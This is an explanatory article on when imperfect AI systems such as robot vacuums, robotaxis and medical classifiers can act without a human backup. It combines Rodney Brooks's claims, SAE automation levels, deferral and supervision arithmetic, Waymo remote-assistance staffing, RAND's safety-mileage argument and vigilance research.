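# Human backup and the cost of error: where imperfect AI systems are allowed to act alone

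## The claim that AI works where a person can step in or where failure is cheap

In artificial intelligence, a human backup is a person who can correct, stop or take over from a system that makes mistakes. The person may watch constantly, wait for a call, or use what the system produces and throw away the bad parts. Much of the AI in use is weak AI in the practical sense that it makes mistakes in its task often enough to need correcting. (Philosophers use the same phrase differently, for AI without a mind.) Some weak systems still run with nobody watching, such as robot vacuum cleaners and the software that picks advertisements for web pages. The obvious explanation is that their error cost is low. Error cost is the harm a mistake does, taking into account how severe it is, whether anyone can undo it and who bears it.

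In "An Inconvenient Truth About AI", a 2021 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that just about every successful deployment of AI either has "a person somewhere in the loop" or does little harm when it fails. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner launched in 2002 that at worst missed a dustball. The company also fielded bomb-disposal robots that year, always with a human supervisor, because a failure could kill someone. A foolish advertisement does almost no harm, and people looking at search results can quickly skip the bad ones. The automated cars on sale when he wrote the article needed a driver who paid attention.

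This generalisation is hard to refute. It covers only systems that work, so a system that fails with a person beside it doesn't disprove the claim. And there is nearly always someone nearby who could count as the backup, if customers and passers-by are included.

In July 2024, Rodney Brooks made this observation the second of three laws in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. His first law is that people who see a system do one task well wildly overestimate its competence at related ones. The second is that most successful deployments have a human somewhere whose intelligence "smooths the edges". The third is that a system without tight limits on its use meets a long tail of special cases, which take decades to find and fix. Chess programs avoided the long tail because chess is a closed world, where no unexpected pieces appear on the board. Roads are not closed in this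 way, because tumbleweed, blizzards and sheets of styrofoam each turn up on rare occasions. Human drivers deal with them by using general knowledge that has little to do with driving.

In the 2024 essay, Brooks also explains why outsiders overlook the human help. Sometimes the helper is the user, who corrects for the system without thinking about it. The Roomba, used in 2021 as an example of a machine whose failures do little harm, is now an example of this kind of help, because it has a handle and its owner picks it up when it gets stuck. In other cases the company hides the helper. Brooks's examples are the two large robotaxi fleets that were operating or had operated in San Francisco, where remote staff stepped in every couple of minutes by Brooks's account, and a big online seller's checkout-free supermarkets, where each customer took up an hour or more of remote workers' time.

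Brooks was still pressing the point on July 26, 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which lists three groups of people behind the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company: agents whom passengers can call from the car, staff who send the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that someone left open. In Brooks's view, this is not the self-driving that the industry promised. The warehouse robots of Brooks's current company, by contrast, have no remote operators, though anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it. That distinction is fair, but both the taxis and the robots have human backup, only of different kinds.

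### Four kinds of human backup

A constant supervisor watches the system and has to step in without being prompted. The driver of a car that steers itself along a motorway has this job, and so did the operators of the bomb-disposal robots. The key measure is the catch rate, the share of the system's mistakes that the person notices and corrects in time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate.

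An on-call helper acts only when the system detects that it is in difficulty and hands the case over, a step known as deferral. A mistake the system makes with full confidence therefore never reaches the helper. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes such a case on a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and each time Brooks walked straight at the car to drive it off. The car turned round and left only later, after a pause that Brooks took to mean a remote worker had finally looked. By then Brooks, a bystander, had prevented any injury the car might have caused.

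On-call help can also run short when one helper covers many cars and too many of them need help at once. During a power cut in the same city on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The company had designed the cars to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm this first. A spike in requests created a backlog, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

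In the third arrangement, the user filters the results. A search engine can be useful even when seven links out of ten are wrong, provided the reader can tell which three are good. The company needs no staff to do the filtering, but this arrangement depends on the user's own knowledge, so it works badly for people who are searching because they do not know the answer.

Finally, a person can review what the system has already done. The supermarket workers watched and rewatched video to work out what a shopper had put in the basket. They could take their time because a credit card charge can wait. A reviewer can reverse a payment or report a fault to the engineers, but cannot undo a collision.

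In any backup arrangement, the person needs the power to change the outcome. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 post by Brooks, mentions a Waymo ride that ended somewhere other than Brooks's house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with human customer support.

### What makes an error costly

People think first of an error's severity, which can range from a missed dustball to a death. Reversibility is separate from severity. A wrong bank transfer may be large but recoverable, while a deleted photograph may matter little to anyone but its owner and be gone for good. Visibility is whether anyone can tell that a mistake has happened. A stuck vacuum cleaner is easy to see, but a disease that a screening program failed to flag goes unnoticed until the patient gets worse. The time left to react also varies, from a whole afternoon for the vacuum cleaner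 to perhaps a second for a car drifting towards a barrier.

How visible an error is and how much time there is to correct it affect both the harm it does and whether a human backup can help. The two halves of Brooks's sentence are therefore not independent. The mistakes that most need a person are often fast or hidden, which makes them the hardest for a person to correct. Bomb disposal may have suited human supervision partly because the robot could sit still while the operator thought.

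Who is harmed by an error also matters. A company that chooses to run a system unsupervised may weigh only its own losses, even though an error that does the company little harm can ruin the person it affects.

### Levels of driving automation and the operating domain

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for who backs up whom. Engineers and regulators use the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, the main professional body for vehicle engineers.

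| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, with help on either steering or speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial automation | The driver, supervising a system that handles both steering and speed | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system, within its operating domain | A person who takes over on request |
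| 4 | High automation | The system, within its operating domain | The system |
| 5 | Full automation | The system, without domain limits | The system |

The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, places or tasks in which a system is designed and permitted to work. It can be very narrow, as in one SAE example of a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A narrow domain excludes many of the rare situations a system would otherwise face, and a low speed limit makes the remaining errors less harmful.

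At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must still be able to notice an alert, which SAE compares to hearing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the system must reach a safe fallback on its own when it cannot continue, for example by pulling over and stopping. SAE also accepts a stop in the lane of travel, which is less obviously safe.

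These levels describe the job the designers gave each party, regardless of how well anyone does it. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. We can therefore use a level to identify who should catch an error, but not to estimate how often errors are caught.

Under SAE's wording, a Level 4 vehicle can receive remote assistance, so Brooks is mistaken when he argues that robotaxis fall short of Level 4 because remote people get them out of trouble. In remote assistance, a distant person only sends advice and the system keeps doing all of the driving. SAE separates this from remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes in real time. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

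Brooks's complaint is much stronger as a point about economics than as one about safety. A fleet that needs many human helpers saves less by doing without drivers, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable. But someone answering requests from a control room cannot prevent a collision that is one second away, so for errors of that kind the car is already acting alone. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel carry paying passengers in several US cities. They are the hardest case for the 2021 claim because their failures can do serious harm and the human in the loop cannot prevent the worst of them.

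### Three claims inside one sentence

Brooks's generalisation is easier to test in pieces:

1. A human backup makes an unreliable system safer. This is false wherever the person misses most of the errors, or does more damage through false overrides, in which a person replaces a correct machine decision with a wrong or needless one.
2. Cheap errors make a backup unnecessary. This is false if small errors pile up over millions of uses, or if the owner has to rescue the machine so often that it saves no work.
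3. Deployment follows error cost. This is false if organisations put dangerous systems to work without an effective backup, or if harmless ones stay on the shelf for unrelated reasons.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, companies might require a supervisor wherever errors have serious consequences, consistent with the third claim, even though the supervisor contributes nothing, contrary to the first.

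Testing the first claim also requires deciding what "safer" is measured against. In an invented example, a machine working alone gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and a person working alone gets 80 wrong. When the person reviews the machine's decisions, they correct 30 of its 50 errors, a catch rate of 60 percent, but also overturn 35 correct decisions. Together they make 55 errors, 20 uncaught and 35 new, which is fewer than the person makes alone but more than the machine does.

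The team made almost a third fewer errors than the person alone, but five more than the machine alone. Since the machine was the better of the two, using it alone would have worked better than pairing them. A study that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A hospital that now relies on unaided doctors needs to know how the team compares with the person alone. A regulator asked to let a company remove its safety drivers needs the comparison with the machine alone. Comparing the team with the better of the two is the stricter test, and it shows whether combining them adds anything.

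The count also weights every error equally. If each of the 30 corrected mistakes would have killed someone and each of the 35 false overrides wasted a minute, the team is by far the best choice.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support the third claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have grave consequences, and predict that this will continue. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because nobody can foresee during testing every condition that a complex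 model will meet.

One cautionary example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

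Danger has slowed the development of self-driving cars as well as their sales. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last, and the process took over two decades. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, add further limits. Even a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, lists slow adoption in safety-critical fields among the pair's good points.

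The evidence doesn't fit this claim neatly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that the 50 kinds of prediction have proliferated, in decisions that can take away people's liberty or their children. High stakes seem to have kept the models simple without preventing their use, perhaps because the people a model misjudges are not the ones who buy it. Hospitals also adopted Epic's tool before its weakness was known, with doctors as backup.

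Adoption is also slow where little can go wrong. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, yet it accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Factories took about 40 years to get much productivity out of electric power, mainly because their layouts had to be redesigned. Brooks estimates that even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes 20 years or more to reach large scale. So we need more evidence before attributing slow adoption in medicine or driving to danger. A better test would keep the technology fixed and change the stakes. For instance, a study could follow one company's driving software from a closed campus to city streets to the freeway, and record at each step whether the company kept a person on board.

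## Calculating when a machine should act alone, ask a person or stay out of use

Whether a company should keep a person on board as the stakes rise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a machine would get a case wrong with probability p, and a person would get the same case wrong with probability q. A wrong decision costs C, whoever makes it. Consulting the person costs h, which covers wages and any delay. A machine that acts alone then has an expected cost of pC, while one that defers has an expected cost of qC + h. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

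(p − q)C > h

The left side is the value of the errors that the person would prevent, and the right side is the price of asking.

As an illustration, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner and a program that reads medical scans are each wrong 5 percent of the time, while a person doing either job is wrong 2 percent of the time. Asking a person then lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points. If a missed patch of floor costs $1 and interrupting the owner costs $2, asking prevents 3 cents' worth of errors on average, so the vacuum cleaner should act alone. If a missed tumour costs $100,000 and a radiologist's reading costs $50, asking prevents $3,000 worth of errors on average, so the program should ask. Asking becomes worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $67 for the vacuum cleaner or about $1,700 for the scans.

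The two machines are equally unreliable and differ only in the costs involved, which fits Brooks's generalisation well. But the formula also requires the person to be more accurate than the machine, a condition that Brooks's sentence lacks. Error cost multiplies the gap between p and q and cannot change its sign. If the machine is more accurate, no error cost is high enough to justify handing the decision to the person, and higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the person out.

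The answer also depends on whose costs go into C. Suppose the hospital would pay only $1,000 of the $100,000 and the patient would bear the rest. Asking the radiologist would then save the hospital $30 per scan and cost it $50. A hospital that counted only its own costs would let the program act alone, although the hospital and patient together would be $2,950 better off per scan if it asked.

The machine should stay out of use when even the cheaper of the two arrangements is worse than present practice. If two radiologists now read every scan, miss 1 percent between them, and charge $200, present practice costs $1,200 per scan, including $1,000 of expected harm. The program alone costs $5,000, and sending every scan to one radiologist costs $2,050, so the hospital should keep its two readers. The vacuum cleaner is worth using because its 5 cents of expected harm is well below the value of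 half an hour spent cleaning the floor by hand.

### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

These sums used average error rates, but some cases are much harder for a machine than others, and a good deferral rule uses that difference. The classic rule comes from the cost-based model of a classifier that may decline to answer, which C. K. Chow proposed in 1970, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c. If the program's best answer has probability m of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − m, so the program should answer only when m is at least 1 − c. For example, if the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of the penalty for an error, m must be at least 90 percent.

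Suppose nine tenths of the illustrative scans are easy, and the program gets 1 percent of them wrong. The remaining tenth are hard, and it gets 41 percent of those wrong, so its overall error rate is still 5 percent. The radiologist misses 2 percent in both groups. The program should now decide the easy scans and the radiologist the hard ones. Together they miss 1.1 percent, fewer than either would alone, and the cost per scan falls to $1,105, less than with the two radiologists. A program that was not worth using when it had to decide every scan becomes worth using once it can identify the hard ones.

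If the program lacks that ability and is just as confident on the hard scans as on the easy ones, it hands over nothing and the error rate goes back to 5 percent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the machine's probability estimates are wrong. It proposed using a separate threshold for each class of answer.

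Another practical difficulty is deciding how bad a refusal is compared with an error. For applications where this is hard, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* discusses instead setting a maximum error rate for the cases the program answers, then having it answer as many as it can without exceeding that rate. A hospital may find it easier to agree on a tolerable miss rate than to weigh a radiologist's time against a missed tumour.

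Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, regardless of who receives the case and how well they will handle it. Research on learning to defer also accounts for the human's errors. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the work that followed, including extensions to several experts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors count equally and consultation carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Adding a penalty for consultation gives the earlier formula with p, q, C and h.

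Their training method adds "hand this over" to the labels the model can choose. It needs past cases with the correct label and the expert's decision for each. On every case, training raises the score of the correct label, and where the expert was right, it also raises the handover score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the handover score is the highest in exactly the cases where the best policy would defer to the expert.

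Training the most accurate model possible and then comparing its confidence with the expert's does not always produce the best team. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a toy example. The data contain two groups of cases, the model can only separate answers with a straight line, and the expert already classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained on all the data ends up with a line that fits neither group well. In the best team, the model is fitted only to the smaller group and the expert handles the larger one. That model would score poorly if tested alone, so a hospital choosing software by its solo accuracy could easily pick the wrong product.

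Consultation costs money during training too, because standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) developed a method that consults at most one expert per case. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40 percent of the queries.

The same reasoning applies to buying information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses both an expert and what to show that expert, such as extra details of a possibly fraudulent transaction. For a given expert, a source of information is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. An expert who does worse unaided can become the best choice when given the right information.

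### When a supervisor makes a good machine worse

In deferral, the machine picks the cases. A constant supervisor sees everything and can interfere anywhere, including where the machine was right. Let d be the catch rate and let f be the false override rate, measured as a share of the machine's correct decisions. The machine's errors survive with probability 1 − d, and its correct decisions turn into errors with probability f. The team's error rate is therefore

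p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Setting this below p and rearranging shows that the supervisor reduces the number of errors only if

p > f/(d + f)

In this example, a supervisor catches 60 percent of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions. The supervisor breaks even when the machine's error rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 percent. The table shows the supervisor's effect on 1,000 decisions by a weak machine that is wrong 10 percent of the time and by a strong one that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

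| Per 1,000 decisions (illustrative) | Weak machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 60 | 6 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 40 | 4 |
| False overrides | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors by the team | 58 | about 24 |

The supervisor lowers the weak machine's error rate from 10 percent to 5.8 percent but raises the strong machine's from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but the strong machine makes few errors to catch and many correct decisions that the supervisor can wrongly overturn. The earlier invented reviewer had a break-even point of 5.8 percent, so the machine in that example, which was wrong 5 percent of the time, was slightly too accurate to benefit from review.

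These counts weight every error equally. Suppose the machine is a car, and a missed error does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, again an illustrative figure. Over 1,000 decisions, the strong machine alone does 10,000 units of harm. With the supervisor, it does 4,000 units through missed errors and about 20 through needless stops. The supervisor cuts the harm by about 60 percent, despite more than doubling the number of errors.

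For this person and the strong machine, supervision reduces harm once a missed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false override, a ratio far below 1,000. At 1,000 to 1, supervision keeps helping until the machine is wrong less than about once in 30,000 decisions. This is the best argument for keeping people beside good machines in dangerous work, but it depends on false overrides doing little harm, which is not always the case. A driver who grabs the wheel at motorway speed can cause a crash, and a doctor who overrules a correct negative result may order an unnecessary operation.

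Supervisors also have to be paid. If a needless stop costs $1 and a missed error costs $1,000, the supervisor of the strong machine prevents about $6 of harm per decision. If the machine becomes ten times more reliable, the same person prevents about 58 cents of harm per decision for the same wage. A company that improves its system will therefore find the supervisor harder to justify on cost, even while that person is still preventing harm.

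### Shared blind spots and private information

The monitoring formula treats d and f as fixed, which lets it pair the same person with any machine. But the catch rate may well fall as the machine improves, because someone who sees an error once a month has less reason to look for one than someone who sees an error every hour. If the strong machine's supervisor caught only 10 percent of errors, the team's error rate would be about 2.9 percent. With the 1,000 to 1 weighting, the reduction in harm would shrink from 60 percent to 10 percent.

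The person's error rate when working alone predicts the catch rate only if the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scans with tumours, a program misses 50 and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their errors are independent, about one tumour will get past both, so the radiologist will catch about 98 percent of the tumours the program misses. If the same faint tumours are hard for both to detect, as many as 20 could get past both, and the catch rate could be as low as 60 percent.

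In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a formula that combines a person's answer with a model's. The formula assumes that, for a given true answer, the person's and the model's answers are statistically independent. This assumption can fail when both have looked at the same picture, and the formula then counts the same evidence twice. They combined 28,997 image classifications by 145 people with a model's, varying the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matched its real accuracy. The best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. They also cite an earlier user study by Bansal and colleagues, in which a better AI model made the team worse.

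The result changed when the model and the person had different evidence. In a second experiment, the model saw images of skin lesions, while another program, standing in for the person, saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. This time the best-calibrated model gave the best combined results.

A person can improve the decisions of even an excellent model if the person has information that the model lacks. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Doctors deciding whether to admit a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding may consider whether the patient takes blood thinners. The standard risk score has nine variables and this is not one of them, so no algorithm trained only on those nine could learn to use it.

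Handing over the whole decision is often a poor way to use such information. In an example by Pugnana and colleagues, the correct answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, and each of the four combinations has a different answer. The machine has one fact and the person has the other. Each can rule out two answers but has to guess between the remaining two, so each is right half the time. Deferral only determines which of them guesses, so no deferral rule can do better than half. If the person tells the machine the missing fact, the machine gets every case right.

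The system may also lack the information needed to identify cases where a person would do better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, no deferral rule can match the ideal one when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. Suppose that for one type of case, the machine is right 90 percent of the time. A doctor is right 99 percent of the time in the three cases out of ten where the patient has mentioned something relevant, and 70 percent of the time in the rest. The doctor is right in about 79 percent of cases overall, so the system never defers. If it could detect which patients had mentioned something relevant, it could defer only those cases, and the team would be right in about 93 percent of all cases.

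One remedy is to let the doctor step in without being asked, but that brings back false overrides. Another is for the machine to ask the doctor for the relevant fact but still make the decision. Remote assistance for robotaxis works roughly this way.

### Seventy helpers for three thousand cars

An on-call helper can be much cheaper than a constant supervisor because many machines share one person. The number of helpers a fleet needs depends on how often each car requests help and how long an answer takes. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. How often the cars request help is not public. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure that month, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

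As an illustration, if each car requested help once an hour and each request took one minute, the fleet would generate 3,000 minutes of work every hour. That would keep an average of 50 helpers busy and leave 20 spare. If the requests were independent of one another, the number in progress would usually stay within about 14 of that average, so all 70 helpers would seldom be busy at once.

If the request rate triples, the fleet needs 150 helpers but has only 70. They can handle 70 requests a minute while 150 come in, so the queue grows by 80 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than 11 minutes. The assumption that requests are independent fails again here, because a power cut like the one in San Francisco in December 2025 makes many cars need help at the same time.

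Waymo's published figures also limit how much human help each ride could have received, without any assumption about how often the cars request it. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That is at most 1.8 minutes of help per ride on average, even if the helpers never paused, so people could not have been driving these cars remotely for most of the journey. If staff stepped in every couple of minutes, as Brooks said of the San Francisco fleets, they could spend only about ten seconds on each intervention during a 20-minute ride.

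Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At the illustrative rate of one minute of help per hour, 20,000 cars would keep 333 helpers busy. Random variation in requests matters less in a large fleet, so a staffing margin of about 15 percent would protect this fleet as well as 40 percent protects the smaller one. The lower margin reduces costs but leaves less slack for surges with a shared cause. With a 15 percent margin, a fleet-wide increase in requests of one fifth would start a growing queue. Spreading the cars over many cities helps because a power cut in one city then affects a smaller share of the fleet.

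A shortage of helpers need not be dangerous, because companies often design their cars to reach a safe fallback if they cannot communicate with a helper in time, according to the Markey report. The shortage then causes delays and blocked streets. It also raises h, because each request makes other cars wait longer, and requests that were worth making on a quiet day may no longer be worth it. Pugnana and colleagues worked out that a system that can consult a person on only a limited share of cases should choose those where the expected gain is largest. A fleet with a backlog would do better to prioritize requests this way than to answer them in the order they arrived.

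Adding more helpers will not fix bad advice. Companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The deferral formula therefore has to include a helper error rate, q, that is greater than zero.

### How much driving it takes to prove a machine safe

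All of these formulas require a value for p. For a vacuum cleaner that misses patches of floor, a person can estimate p by watching it for a few afternoons. Measuring how often a self-driving car makes a fatal mistake is much harder, because the standard is set by human drivers, who very rarely make one.

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and let r be its true death rate per mile. The chance of this record is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. If rn equals 3, that chance is about 5 percent, and a higher rate would make it smaller. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians often call this the rule of three.

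*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

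This is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would very probably fail. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 percent. They did the same for a test that would have an 80 percent chance of showing that a fleet was better than human drivers if its true death rate was 20 percent lower.

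| What the miles have to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller safety improvements take more driving to prove. A fleet only 5 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 215 billion miles to show the difference. By the same formula, a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would need about 1.1 billion miles, though the approximation is rough when so few deaths are expected.

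Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before selling them. Fleets have since grown. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's do, would need about eight years. These miles come from a service that already carries passengers, so the evidence arrives after the decision to deploy.

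The benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the human death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to match it. Later testimony from RAND put the rate for 2015 at 1.12, slightly above the 2013 figure. National averages include motorcycles, trucks and every kind of road, so they are a rough standard for taxis that work in particular cities.

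The rule of three helps to explain why machines are more often left unsupervised when their errors are cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will accept ten cents of expected harm per mile from each type of error. A scrape that costs $100 is then tolerable once every 1,000 miles, and 3,000 miles without a scrape are enough to show that a car meets the standard. A death valued at $10 million is tolerable once every 100 million miles, and showing that the car meets that standard takes 300 million miles without a death. With a fixed allowance for harm, the distance needed rises in direct proportion to the cost of the error, so a machine whose errors are cheap can be shown to be safe enough much sooner. Some machines that people now supervise may already be safe enough to work alone, though nobody can yet show it.

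Proving that a car is safe on its own takes even more test miles when a safety driver is at the wheel, because the driver may have prevented some crashes. If, for example, the driver catches 90 percent of the mistakes that would have killed someone, 275 million miles without a death show only that the car alone would cause fewer than about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Companies try to correct for this by reconstructing what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in, but the result depends on how realistic the reconstruction is.

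One objection to the RAND argument is that it starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor who signs as Lorenzo points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. On this view, we should ask how much a clean record adds to people's existing confidence. As an illustration, suppose a new car has either half the human death rate or three times that rate, and it drives 100 million miles without killing anyone. An engineer who began 90 percent sure that the car was the safer kind should end up more than 99 percent sure, while a sceptic who began at 10 percent should reach only about 63 percent. Lorenzo accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people had before it.

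## Experiments on whether people notice and correct a machine's errors

The formulas for supervision need a catch rate and a false override rate, and the values used so far were only illustrations. Psychologists have been measuring something close to the catch rate since the 1940s. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched.

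In a clock test for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had people watch a hand move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. According to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) compares early results from three laboratories. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to a little above 50.

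The decline doesn't seem to be caused by lack of effort. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. In many experiments false alarms fell along with detections, which fits the second and third explanations. A supervisor who behaves like this misses more of the machine's errors as the shift goes on, but also overrides it less often when it is right.

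Making signals rarer has the same two effects. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Such rows made up between 2 and 36 percent of the total. When they were rarer, people caught a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. A better machine makes fewer errors, so its supervisor is likely to catch a smaller share of them, which hurts the team, but also to override fewer of its correct decisions, which helps.

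### Bainbridge's argument about the leftover tasks

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied findings like these to industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An operator who has spent a long time only watching the machine may be inexperienced again by the time it fails.

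Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has to act without it. Checking the computer's decisions as it makes them is also hard, because the computer works faster and weighs more variables than a person can follow. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

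The paper uses other people's experiments to make an argument about the plants and cockpits of its time. It already links human backup to the cost of an error and the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Read as advice, Brooks's generalisation would put a person in the loop in that last case, where Bainbridge expected a person to be too slow.

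Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. At the time, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. The next generation would not have those skills.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. It overlaps with automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and manual work competes with monitoring for their attention.

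*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports experiments in which 40 people took part in four half-hour flight simulations. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. People noticed far fewer of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability was constant, apparently because they had largely stopped checking it.

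Skitka's *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of lapse. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, that each required a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice about six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate.

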